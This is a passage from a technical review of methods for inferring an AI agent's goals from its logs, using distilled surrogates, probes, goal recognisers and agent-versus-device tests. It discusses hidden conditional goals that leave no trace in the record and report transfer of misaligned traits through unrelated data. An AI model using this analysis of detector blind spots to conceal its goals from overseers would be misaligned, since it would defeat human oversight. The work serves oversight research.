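How faithful a copy looks also depends on how finely we compare it with the original. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) studied SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent whose developers had trained it on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between agents, which is 0 when two agents take each kind of action equally often and 1 when they have no actions in common. The divergence was 0.25 between this student and its teacher, compared with an average of 0.52 between generations of the same model family and 0.53 when one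 model ran in two different software frameworks. By this measure, the student was a close copy. Yet it shared only 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures, which are more specific patterns of tool use, in runs where it solved the task, and 19.3% where it failed. It was also one of the two agents easiest to identify from their trajectories. A detector might therefore work on this student if it relied on the overall mix of actions, but could mislead if it relied on particular routines.

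Training on written reasoning has produced a similar mismatch. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with six students trained on its reasoning, using the number of tokens (pieces of text) as a measure of effort. Overall, the students spread their effort much as the teacher did, but their effort on individual questions had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the teacher's. The same models had averaged 0.39 before distillation, although the drop was only marginally significant. The students' average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, but the length of their reasoning would have been a poor guide to which questions the teacher found hard.

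### Copying the mechanism

A surrogate can match the agent's outputs using a different mechanism, so a detector that searches the surrogate's internals for the agent's own computation may not find it (the proxy fidelity problem). Distillation studies give some indication of how different the two mechanisms can be.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the language model GPT2 with its student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers. The task was to continue a numbered sequence such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The researchers disabled the parts of each network in turn and identified its circuit for the task as the parts whose loss weakened the preference for the right number by at least 20%. With its circuit intact, the teacher gave the right number roughly 450 times the probability of a wrong one, and the student roughly 40 times. Disabling the circuit removed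 the preference in both.

But the two circuits differed. The student relied more heavily on fewer parts, some of which combined jobs that the teacher divided among several. The teacher had an attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier in the text, that mainly tracked the previous number, and the student had no equivalent. Haskins and Adams found similar changes in two other pairs of models. A student with half the layers has to reorganise the computation somehow, so a surrogate of the agent's own size might preserve more, but an observer who doesn't know the agent's architecture can't be sure of matching its size.

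In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) measured more directly whether a circuit carries over, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 3 billion as the student. The models had to track which object was in which box. The researchers tested each model whole, then again with every attention head outside the relevant circuit disabled.

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, circuit only |
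|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 85% | 81% |
| Student before distillation | 72% | 70% |
| Student trained on outputs | 78% | 71% |
| Student trained on outputs, changing only the circuit | 77% | 75% |
| Same, with the circuit's activations also matched to the teacher's | 82% | 79% |

Ordinary training on outputs improved the student by six percentage points but its circuit by only one, so most of the improvement apparently came from elsewhere in the network. Training the student to match the teacher's activations transferred the circuit better, but an observer working from logs doesn't have those activations.

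Similar activations don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, damaged a language model and then restored its internal activations until they closely resembled the original's. The two models scored about 0.99 out of 1 on centred kernel alignment, which compares which inputs each network represents in similar ways. But the restored model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still between a hundred and ten thousand times the original's. Training it to match the original's outputs instead brought its perplexity to within about 1% of the original's and made the two agree on the most likely next token 98% of the time, although their activations were no more alike than before.

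The explanation is that activations have an effect only through the weights that read them. If a layer computes $hW$ from activations $h$, we can rotate the activations to $hQ$ and change the weights to $Q^{\top}W$. The output stays the same, because

$$(hQ)(Q^{\top}W) = hW.$$

Such rotations don't change the similarity score, but the score also leaves out the weights applied to the activations, so it can be high even when those weights no longer work with them. Because two networks can behave identically while their activations differ by a rotation, an observer has to align the activations before applying a probe trained on one network to the other.

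### What the record never showed

An agent may also have abilities or tendencies that never appeared in its recorded behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether these survive copying. They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an otherwise similar "oracle" model on only the English text. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages. One student started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle almost perfectly.

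The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the reference model relearned it quickly, while the student with the random start learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never known it. The results were similar when the hidden ability was multiplication and division and the visible one was addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore have nearly the same outputs while only one has a hidden ability, which in this experiment came from the starting weights.

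Another experiment is closer to copying an unfamiliar agent. Lee and colleagues used several standard methods to suppress Korean in the model that knew it. A little further training undid the suppression. When they distilled the suppressed model into a student with random starting weights, the student kept the English but was much slower to regain the Korean. The outcome depended on how well the suppression had worked, since a teacher that still shows traces of an ability can pass them on.

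These were abilities, but the same reasoning applies to a goal that an agent pursues only under some condition. If the condition never occurs in the record and the agent's other behaviour shows no trace of the goal, a surrogate whose starting point is unrelated to the agent's cannot acquire it. Fine-tuning the surrogate or searching for inputs that trigger the goal would not reveal it even if the agent had it.

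### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparent exception. In its main experiment, a teacher language model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a student from the same base model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could also pass between models.

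The effect can be large but fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with other animals. In one setting, a student fine-tuned and tested with the same system prompt ("You are Qwen…") named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. When tested without that prompt, the same student named wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

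Cloud and colleagues also devised a simpler version with images of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The teacher had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten ordinary outputs. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise, and learned to reproduce only the teacher's ghost outputs. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing.

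The explanation lies in how training changes the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $L$ the loss on the teacher's own task. The teacher takes a small training step, $\delta = -\eta \nabla L(\theta_0)$. This also changes the outputs that the student will copy, by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

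$$\Delta = \alpha J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \alpha \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the copied outputs. Its loss on the teacher's task changes by about $\nabla L \cdot \Delta = -(\alpha/\eta)\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$, so it gets better at a task it isn't trained on. The inputs can be noise or numbers, because the argument holds even if they are unrelated to the trait.

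A model with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Suppose the student copies the output $w_1 + w_2$, the trait is $w_1$, and both weights start at zero. The teacher raises $w_1$ to 1, which makes the output 1. A student that matches this output by gradient descent from zero ends with $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, so it acquires half of the trait. In a student with an unrelated start, the same output might depend on the weights differently, for example as $w_2 - w_1$. Matching an output of 1 then gives $w_1 = -0.5$, the opposite of the trait.

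*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem guarantees only the first step near the shared start. Kitkana and Arora tested later steps and found that the direction that improved imitation and the direction that improved digit classification were almost at right angles throughout training, but had a slight positive overlap on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%. The student still imitated the extra outputs just as well, so measuring only the copy's fit would not have shown which student could classify digits.

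### Starting weights as a key

These results do not contradict the data processing inequality, but they break the chain that it assumes. The starting weights $\theta_0$ influence both the record and the surrogate. Suppose an agent's goal is a single bit, and it records this bit after flipping it or not according to a random secret key. By itself, the record contains no information about the goal. A surrogate that starts with the key can recover the goal exactly, so it contains one bit where the record contained none. In terms of the proof, $I(G;S \mid D)$ is no longer zero. The correct limit becomes

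$$I(G;S) \le I(G;\, D, \theta_0).$$

A student's starting weights can help it recover the teacher's goal even if they do not contain that goal. In the owl experiment, the starting weights were those of the ordinary base model, before anyone told the teacher to love owls. They helped to extract information that was already in the numbers but that a human reader could not use. In the Korean experiment, by contrast, the student that began from the reference model already had the hidden ability in its starting weights.

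A partial match between teacher and student may be enough for a preference to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must share the internal structures that turn a preference into a shift in the numbers the teacher generates, and that they need the same starting weights unless training on similar data produces those structures anyway. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without shared starting weights. They gave small Pythia language models a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers from those models. Control students trained on numbers from the unmodified models. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and by how much those students typically exceeded their own controls.

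| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

All four effects were statistically significant, but the one without shared weights or data order was usually tiny. Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained for students with the teacher's base model, but only 5% to 36% remained in another model family.

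Researchers have not settled what else the effect requires. Nief and colleagues saw it disappear when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on to them, but Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia when all the weights were trained. Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a single direction in the network's activations, which the student learned from the teacher. Undoing the student's change along this direction removed more than half of the acquired preference.

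An observer who knows which base model an agent came from could use this effect by starting the surrogate from that model. The surrogate might then reveal a trait that nobody could see in the logs. The observer would also need a control surrogate trained on outputs from the unmodified base model, because training on any numbers may shift a model's preferences. If the trait didn't appear, that would be weak evidence that the agent lacked it, because Blank and colleagues found four animals for which the preference did not transfer at all. Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model passed on a preference well but acquired one poorly. These later studies mostly concern favourite animals and do not test whether an agent's goal in a task transfers through logs of its actions.

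### What each detector needs

| Detector | What the surrogate must share with the agent | Whether training on the record provides it |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, or comparing how well candidate goals explain the actions | Action probabilities in recorded states | Yes, with enough data |
| Running the surrogate in the original environment | Whole trajectories | Often, if errors don't build up |
| Running it in a changed environment | Actions in states outside the record | Only if the two systems generalise alike |
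| Searching for a goal or a planning process inside it | Internal mechanism | Not reliably |
| Fine-tuning it or searching for triggers | Dispositions the agent never showed | Generally not, unless the two share starting weights |

A probe can belong to either of two rows, depending on the claim it supports. If researchers train it on surrogates of agents with known goals, it may predict the goals of similar agents even when the surrogates work quite differently inside. For this use, the surrogates only need to copy the recorded behaviour accurately, because they serve to make the information about goals in that behaviour easier to extract. To claim that the agent itself represents its goal in the way the probe found, researchers would need a surrogate that shares the agent's internal mechanism. The same distinction applies to fine-tuned language models that describe their own behaviour,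 since a description can be accurate for the copy but wrong about the original.

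## Probes and recognisers trained on observed trajectories

Researchers can train a goal detector on agents whose goals they already know. They record trajectories from many such agents, train a model on them, train a probe or an output layer to identify the goal, and apply the result to a new agent. This can work because predicting actions well often requires information about the agent's apparent goal. However, a detector can also score well for reasons unrelated to the new agent's goal.

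### Why a predictor may track the goal

Suppose that a population contains agents with different goals and that each agent keeps its goal $g$ throughout. An agent with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_g(a \mid s)$. A model that has seen the agent's history $h_t$ makes the best possible prediction by averaging over the goals:

$$P(a_t \mid s_t, h_t) = \sum_g P(g \mid h_t)\,\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t).$$

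Each new action then changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid h_{t+1}) \propto P(g \mid h_t)\,\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Suppose, for example, that half the agents in a building want to reach the kitchen and turn left at each junction with probability 0.8. The other half want to reach the garden and turn left with probability 0.2. After an agent turns left once, the probability that it wants the kitchen is 0.8, and the probability that it turns left again is 0.68. After two left turns, these probabilities rise to 0.94 and 0.76. A model trained only to predict turns will therefore do better if its activations encode something equivalent to the probability of each goal.

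The formula also implies that training does not favour representing the difference between two goals that lead to the same actions in every recorded state, because moving probability from one to the other changes no prediction. If a network is trained to imitate a single agent with a single goal, the goal is the same in every training example, so the network can build its effects into the weights without any activation that varies with the goal. The argument applies to a model trained on many agents, or on one agent whose goal changes.

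Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested the general idea on hidden Markov models, which are systems that move between hidden states at random and emit a symbol at each move. Let $\eta$ be a row vector with the probability of each hidden state, and let $T^{(x)}$ contain the probabilities of emitting symbol $x$ while moving from one state to another. After seeing $x$, an ideal observer updates to

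$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A fixed goal is the special case in which the hidden state never changes.

The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its activations to $\eta$. For a process with three hidden states, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the map recovered this pattern from a plane within the 64-dimensional activations. In another process, some beliefs differ even though they give the same prediction for the next symbol, and the network represented these beliefs differently. Differences in belief explained 95% of the variation in distance between its representations, while differences in next-symbol predictions explained 31%. This is encouraging for goal detection, since two goals may require the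 same next step but different steps later. But the researchers found these distinctions only when they combined the activations of all layers, so a probe on the last layer would have missed them.

A hidden cause that stays the same is closer to a goal than one that changes. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes via a context-invariant mechanism*, trained networks of about 4,000 parameters on short sequences in which one cause with two possible values influences two symbols. Each symbol agrees with the cause with probability $p$, so it raises or lowers the log-odds of the cause by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p = 0.9$, two symbols that agree make the odds 81 to 1, and two that conflict cancel out. The networks developed a coordinate that carried the direction of the evidence, and a later normalisation step turned it into an approximate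 posterior. They also handled combinations of symbols withheld from training, though much less accurately.

When several agents interact, a network may hold a separate belief about each one. In *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), a transformer learned to predict two simple automata that respond to each other, and linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs about both almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the belief about one automaton with a belief from another sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. But they also prove that any pair of interacting data streams can be described as two agents responding to each other, so finding separate beliefs in a surrogate does not prove that the data came from two agents, let alone from agents with goals.

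An observer may not need to train the trajectory model. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long sequences of symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, although the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well.

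More training doesn't always bring the activations closer to the ideal beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained one small transformer for 100 million steps. The error of a probe for the ideal beliefs fell for tens of millions of steps, then rose and began to level off. A finite network can't compute those beliefs exactly, so it may learn something slightly different.

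### Learning from a population

The hidden variables in these experiments were states of small random processes. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues had already applied the same approach to agents with goals. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts. One summarises an agent's past episodes in a short vector called the character embedding, another summarises the current episode, and the third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

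In one experiment, agents moved around gridworlds containing four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them. ToMnet learned only to predict behaviour, but when its character embedding had two dimensions, agents with the same favourite object still clustered together. The researchers therefore needed labels only to identify which cluster matched which object. When the agents were trained neural networks, ToMnet needed more dimensions, and the researchers found little structure in the embedding until they added a penalty that limited how much information it could carry.

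ToMnet also learned what to expect of agents in general. The experiments used several "species" of agents that chose randomly among five actions, each agent with its own fixed probabilities. In one species most agents nearly always repeated a favourite action, and in another they varied their actions much more. After seeing an agent move left once, an observer should estimate the chance that it will move left again at about 96% for the first species but only 25% for the second. A ToMnet trained on one species made worse predictions about the others because the expectations it had learned were wrong for them.

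Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the prediction of actions and train a network to go straight from behaviour to rewards. For each training task, they need some trajectories and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network condenses the trajectories $T$ into a vector, and another takes this vector and a state $s$ and estimates the reward there. The researchers prove that, with enough data and a suitable model, the estimate approaches the average reward over all the possibilities that remain after seeing the trajectories:

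$$\hat r(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid T].$$

The method does not assume that the agent is rational. In some tests, a simulated robot arm reached for a point displaced from the goal or, in the most extreme version, for the goal's mirror image. The network still inferred good rewards, because it had learned from the labels how such arms behave. In a harder task, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and move it, but the demonstrations showed it only reaching towards the goal. A new policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Policies that imitated the demonstrations ended no closer to the goal than they had started.

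This flexibility requires a lot of labelled data. When the arm circled around a wrong position, 80 training tasks with 100 labelled states each gave a score of 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for picking and placing. With 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states each, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.78. The method also works only if the new agent misbehaves in the same way as the training agents. A network trained only on arms that reach for the mirror image of their goal would put an ordinary arm's goal on the wrong side. The labels thus supply the assumption that rules out an anti-rational explanation, which no amount of unlabelled behaviour could do.

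In GRAIL, the labels only sort the demonstrations by goal, so that Elhadad and colleagues can train one imitation policy $\pi_g$ for each. They score a new partial trajectory of $T$ steps by how closely each policy's actions match the observed ones:

$$S_g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t\rVert^2.$$

GRAIL picks the goal with the highest score. In one test, the simulated agent could reach either of two goals by several equally short routes, but it always set off north for the first goal and east for the second. GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20% of the path. Another method, GRAQL, which learns from rewards how to reach each goal and assumes near-optimal behaviour, did little better than chance. GRAIL's success depended on training on this agent's habits, so it would probably misjudge an agent that set off east for the first goal.

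### How early the goal becomes visible

Elhadad and colleagues also tested six candidate goals in a small grid, using ten demonstrations per goal (seven for training and three for testing). Some agents took the shortest path, while others made pointless turns. GRAIL used behavioural cloning in this test. The table shows the $F_1$ score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications and equals 1 when there are none.

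| Share of path seen | GRAQL, shortest paths | GRAIL, shortest paths | GRAQL, pointless turns | GRAIL, pointless turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The method that assumed optimal behaviour did better when the agents behaved optimally, and learning from demonstrations did better when they made pointless turns. The scores varied a good deal between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

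*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* sets a harder problem, with 24 possible destinations. The simulated pedestrians have lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The main model takes as input 15 other paths by the same pedestrian and part of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from only these estimates and the partial path. The table shows how often four recognisers and a simple baseline predicted the right destination for pedestrians and combinations of false beliefs that were not in the training data.

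| Share of path seen | Most-visited place | Current path only | Past and current paths | Main model | Hand-built Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 10% | 18% | 17% | 30% |
| 50% | 14% | 28% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| 75% | 14% | 41% | 41% | 52% | 58% |
| 100% | 14% | 44% | 45% | 56% | 94% |

The model in the "past and current paths" column also learned to estimate preferences and beliefs, but its destination output did not have to rely on them. After a quarter of the path, the model given only the current path did worse than predicting the place the pedestrian had visited most often. The Bayesian model used the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, which helped it most at the end of the path, when only one destination still fitted the route.

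In ordinary tests with familiar kinds of false belief, the main model did about as well for new pedestrians as for known ones (both 36% at the halfway point). The new pedestrians had different preferences, but the same simulator planned their routes. ToMnet's 120 test agents likewise had the same three designs and four possible favourite objects as its 120 training agents, and differed only in the random seeds used to train them. Neither test measured how well a recogniser would do with an agent built in a different way.

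### What the labels contribute

Some methods make the observer's expectations explicit. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that plans only a limited distance ahead, and multiply the evidence from its behaviour by a prior probability for each goal. With two goals, this gives

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid \tau)}{P(g_2 \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \times \frac{P(\tau \mid g_1)}{P(\tau \mid g_2)}$$

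for a trajectory $\tau$. A trained detector picks up the first factor on the right from how common each label is in its training data, usually without anyone writing it down.

Suppose researchers train a detector on 100 CoinRun agents, of which 90 seek the coin and 10 just head right. All the recordings come from the original levels, where the two kinds of agent behave identically, so the detector can do no better than always answer "coin". It will be correct 90% of the time on agents from the same population, but only half the time on a test set with equal numbers of each kind.

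The prior still matters when there is some evidence. Suppose researchers move the coin, and a coin-seeker misses it with probability 0.1 while an agent heading right misses it with probability 0.5. If an agent misses the coin, the odds that it is a coin-seeker fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1. Coin-seeking is still the more probable goal, at 64%, although the miss itself favours heading right by a factor of five. After a second miss, the probability of coin-seeking falls to 26%. For an agent from an unfamiliar source, an observer should ask for the likelihood ratio, here five, and supply their own prior.

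A method that estimates rewards would hide the problem in a different way. If each goal were worth 1, the estimate of Schwarzer and colleagues on the original levels would approach 0.9 for the coin and 0.1 for the right-hand end. That reward function is sensible for planning under uncertainty, but it describes an agent with two goals, and no agent in the training set had both. GRAIL weighs the candidate goals equally, so common labels have no direct advantage. But if the behaviour were identical, its two policies would differ only because of chance differences in sampling and training, which would then determine the goal it inferred.

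Some of the agents in the ToMnet experiments were blind and could not seek out their favourite object, so their behaviour gave no information about which object that was. The part of the character embedding that normally encoded the favourite stayed at its default value. An observer can recognise this value as "unknown", but a detector that had to name an object would have produced a guess.

The pedestrian study shows how unbalanced labels can make a detector look better than it is. The main model was correct in 76.1% of its judgements about whether a pedestrian believed a place was open. But no pedestrian thought that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so always answering "open" would have been correct at least 79% of the time. The researchers point out that accuracy mostly reflects the open places, and they prefer an $F_1$ score for the closed ones. The model scored 33% on that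 measure, while always answering "open" would score zero. The model had therefore learned something about false beliefs, but its overall accuracy did not show this.

The labels can also be wrong. Agents in a simulator that plans towards a chosen destination have known goals, but for a trained network the obvious label is the reward used in training. That would label the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin as a coin-seeker. A detector trained on such labels would learn to predict what agents were trained to do, which may differ from what they learned to pursue. Researchers can avoid this by testing each training agent in situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour, then labelling it by what it does there.

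### Features that go along with the goal

A probe may also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the goal, such as location, since agents tend to be near their destination by the end of a path. In the pedestrian study, the complete path included the destination, so naming the last place on it should have been right nearly every time. The main model's 56% accuracy at that point is therefore weak evidence of whether it had inferred the pedestrian's goal. Even halfway along the path, a probe could do well by naming the nearest place. A stricter test would compare agents that have different goals but are at the same spot and facing the same way.

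Balcells and colleagues faced a similar overlap between beliefs and predictions. In one of their four families of processes, each belief corresponds to exactly one prediction for the next symbol, and a linear map converts one into the other, so no linear probe can distinguish a model that represents the hidden state from one that represents only the next symbol. In the other three families, beliefs and predictions differ, and the probes found more information about beliefs than the predictions could account for.

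In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used a more realistic setting, steering a language model in one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary text. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the model's direction occasionally changed to a neighbouring one. A probe on a second model trained on this text recovered the ideal beliefs about the current direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But a probe on a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first probe's success therefore came from recognising the directions, and only the remaining 0.08 could reflect what the model had learned about how they followed one another.

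In the same study, Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each of the eight directions, and the averages formed a ring in the right order. This ring was misleading. After a change of direction, the activations still carried traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour, and those traces alone would produce a ring. The obvious ring disappeared when the analysis used only text from before the first change. A more targeted analysis found a weaker ring, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. A map of goals inside a surrogate could mislead in the same way if agents often visit one place on the way to another.

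### Checking the probe and the surrogate

Even when a probe's output tracks the goal, the probe may have computed the goal itself instead of reading it from the surrogate. In the earlier example of agents at a junction, a flexible classifier can identify an agent's goal from the raw record by checking whether the agent chose the side with the food. If the same classifier succeeds on a surrogate's activations, those activations may encode only which side had the food and which side the agent chose.

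In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn the task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels from a language model's activations. The model could not have learned to represent random labels, so the probe could succeed only by recognising the words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with low selectivity predicts random labels almost as well as real ones, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

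Researchers could adapt this to trajectories by giving each starting square a random label and having the probe predict that label for new agents that start from the same squares. Giving each agent its own random label wouldn't work, because the probe could not have learned the labels of the new agents it is tested on.

Shuffling the labels is a simpler but weaker check. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which beliefs went with which activations, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, which showed that the fractal was not an artefact of fitting so many dimensions. But shuffling destroys every connection between activations and labels, so a surrogate that only stored its input could still beat this control if the probe could work out the goal from that input.

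To find out whether the surrogate adds anything, researchers also need to train a classifier directly on the raw trajectories, with the same labels and test agents. This classifier should be about as flexible as the surrogate and probe combined, because a linear one would fail at the junction and make any surrogate look good by comparison.

Schwarzer and colleagues provide the closest comparison in these studies, having tested a version of their method on the gridworld benchmark of Shah and colleagues. For all twelve kinds of agent, inferring rewards directly from the policy did at least as well as first learning a planner from known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to the direct method avoiding errors from an imperfect model of the agent's planning.

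Intermediate steps can still improve predictions. In the pedestrian study, two models received the same paths and labels, but only one had to predict destinations through its estimates of preferences and beliefs. That model was more accurate with unfamiliar beliefs, at 56% against 45% for complete paths. The improvement seems to come from estimating preferences, since removing the part that estimated beliefs changed accuracy in the standard tests by less than one percentage point.

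A surrogate is most likely to help when there are many recordings of behaviour but few agents with known goals. It can learn the regularities of behaviour from unlabelled recordings, as ToMnet did, and so make the probe's task simpler. A fair test would train the probe and the raw-trajectory classifier on the same few labelled agents, and use the unlabelled ones only to train the surrogate.

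## Classifiers that ask whether a policy pursues any goal

Goal recognisers usually assume that the agent has a goal, and would assign one even to a random walk. Testing this assumption requires an alternative that explains the behaviour without goals, and the result depends heavily on which alternative the observer chooses.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) define a device as a system we describe directly by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an agent as one we describe by what it tries to maximise. We can describe any system either way, so they ask which description predicts its behaviour better. Langosco and colleagues later applied this test to their gridworld policies.

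Let $x$ be the inputs a system received and $y$ the actions it took. The probability of those actions under each kind of explanation is a weighted average:

$$M_{\text{device}}(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_{\text{agent}}(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $d$ is a possible device, $u$ is a possible goal, $\pi_u$ is the behaviour of an agent with that goal, and the weights $w$ are prior probabilities. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

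$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}(y \mid x)}{M_{\text{agent}}(y \mid x) + M_{\text{device}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The experiments used a gridworld with four balloons, each a candidate goal. The model agents chose a best move except for occasional errors. Orseau and colleagues averaged over every possible error rate, so the observer didn't need to know how competent the agent was. The model devices could respond only to what was in the square ahead and to their last move. The table shows how badly each explanation predicted a trajectory (its negative log-likelihood). Lower values mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

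| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight run, the odds favour an agent by about 940 to 1. Even an observer who started with only a 1% probability that it was an agent would end up about 90% sure. The roundabout route is also attributed to an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

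The system that changed its target counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. With fixed goals, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation. The test, which has no "neither" option, gave the random walk a 0.92 probability of being a device, even though guessing each move at random would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation.

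A classifier can label a system an agent even if the system doesn't plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. They place a thermostat near the borderline, because describing its goal is about as simple as describing its mechanism.

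If the devices include every computer program, some will be planners with a goal written into them. The agent explanation's advantage is then at most the fixed number of bits needed to write the planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises slow programs.

### Measuring the distance from chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a simpler rival, a policy that chooses uniformly at random. Their measure is maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a utility function $U$, which plays the part of a reward function, it is

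$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\pi_\beta$ is the maximum-causal-entropy policy for $U$. The formula measures how much better we can predict the agent by supposing that it pursues $U$, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and smells cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best-fitting policy also does so with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does one that always avoids it, because $\beta$ can be negative. MEG therefore can't distinguish a rational agent from an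 anti-rational one, but this doesn't matter if the question is only whether the behaviour is directed at something.

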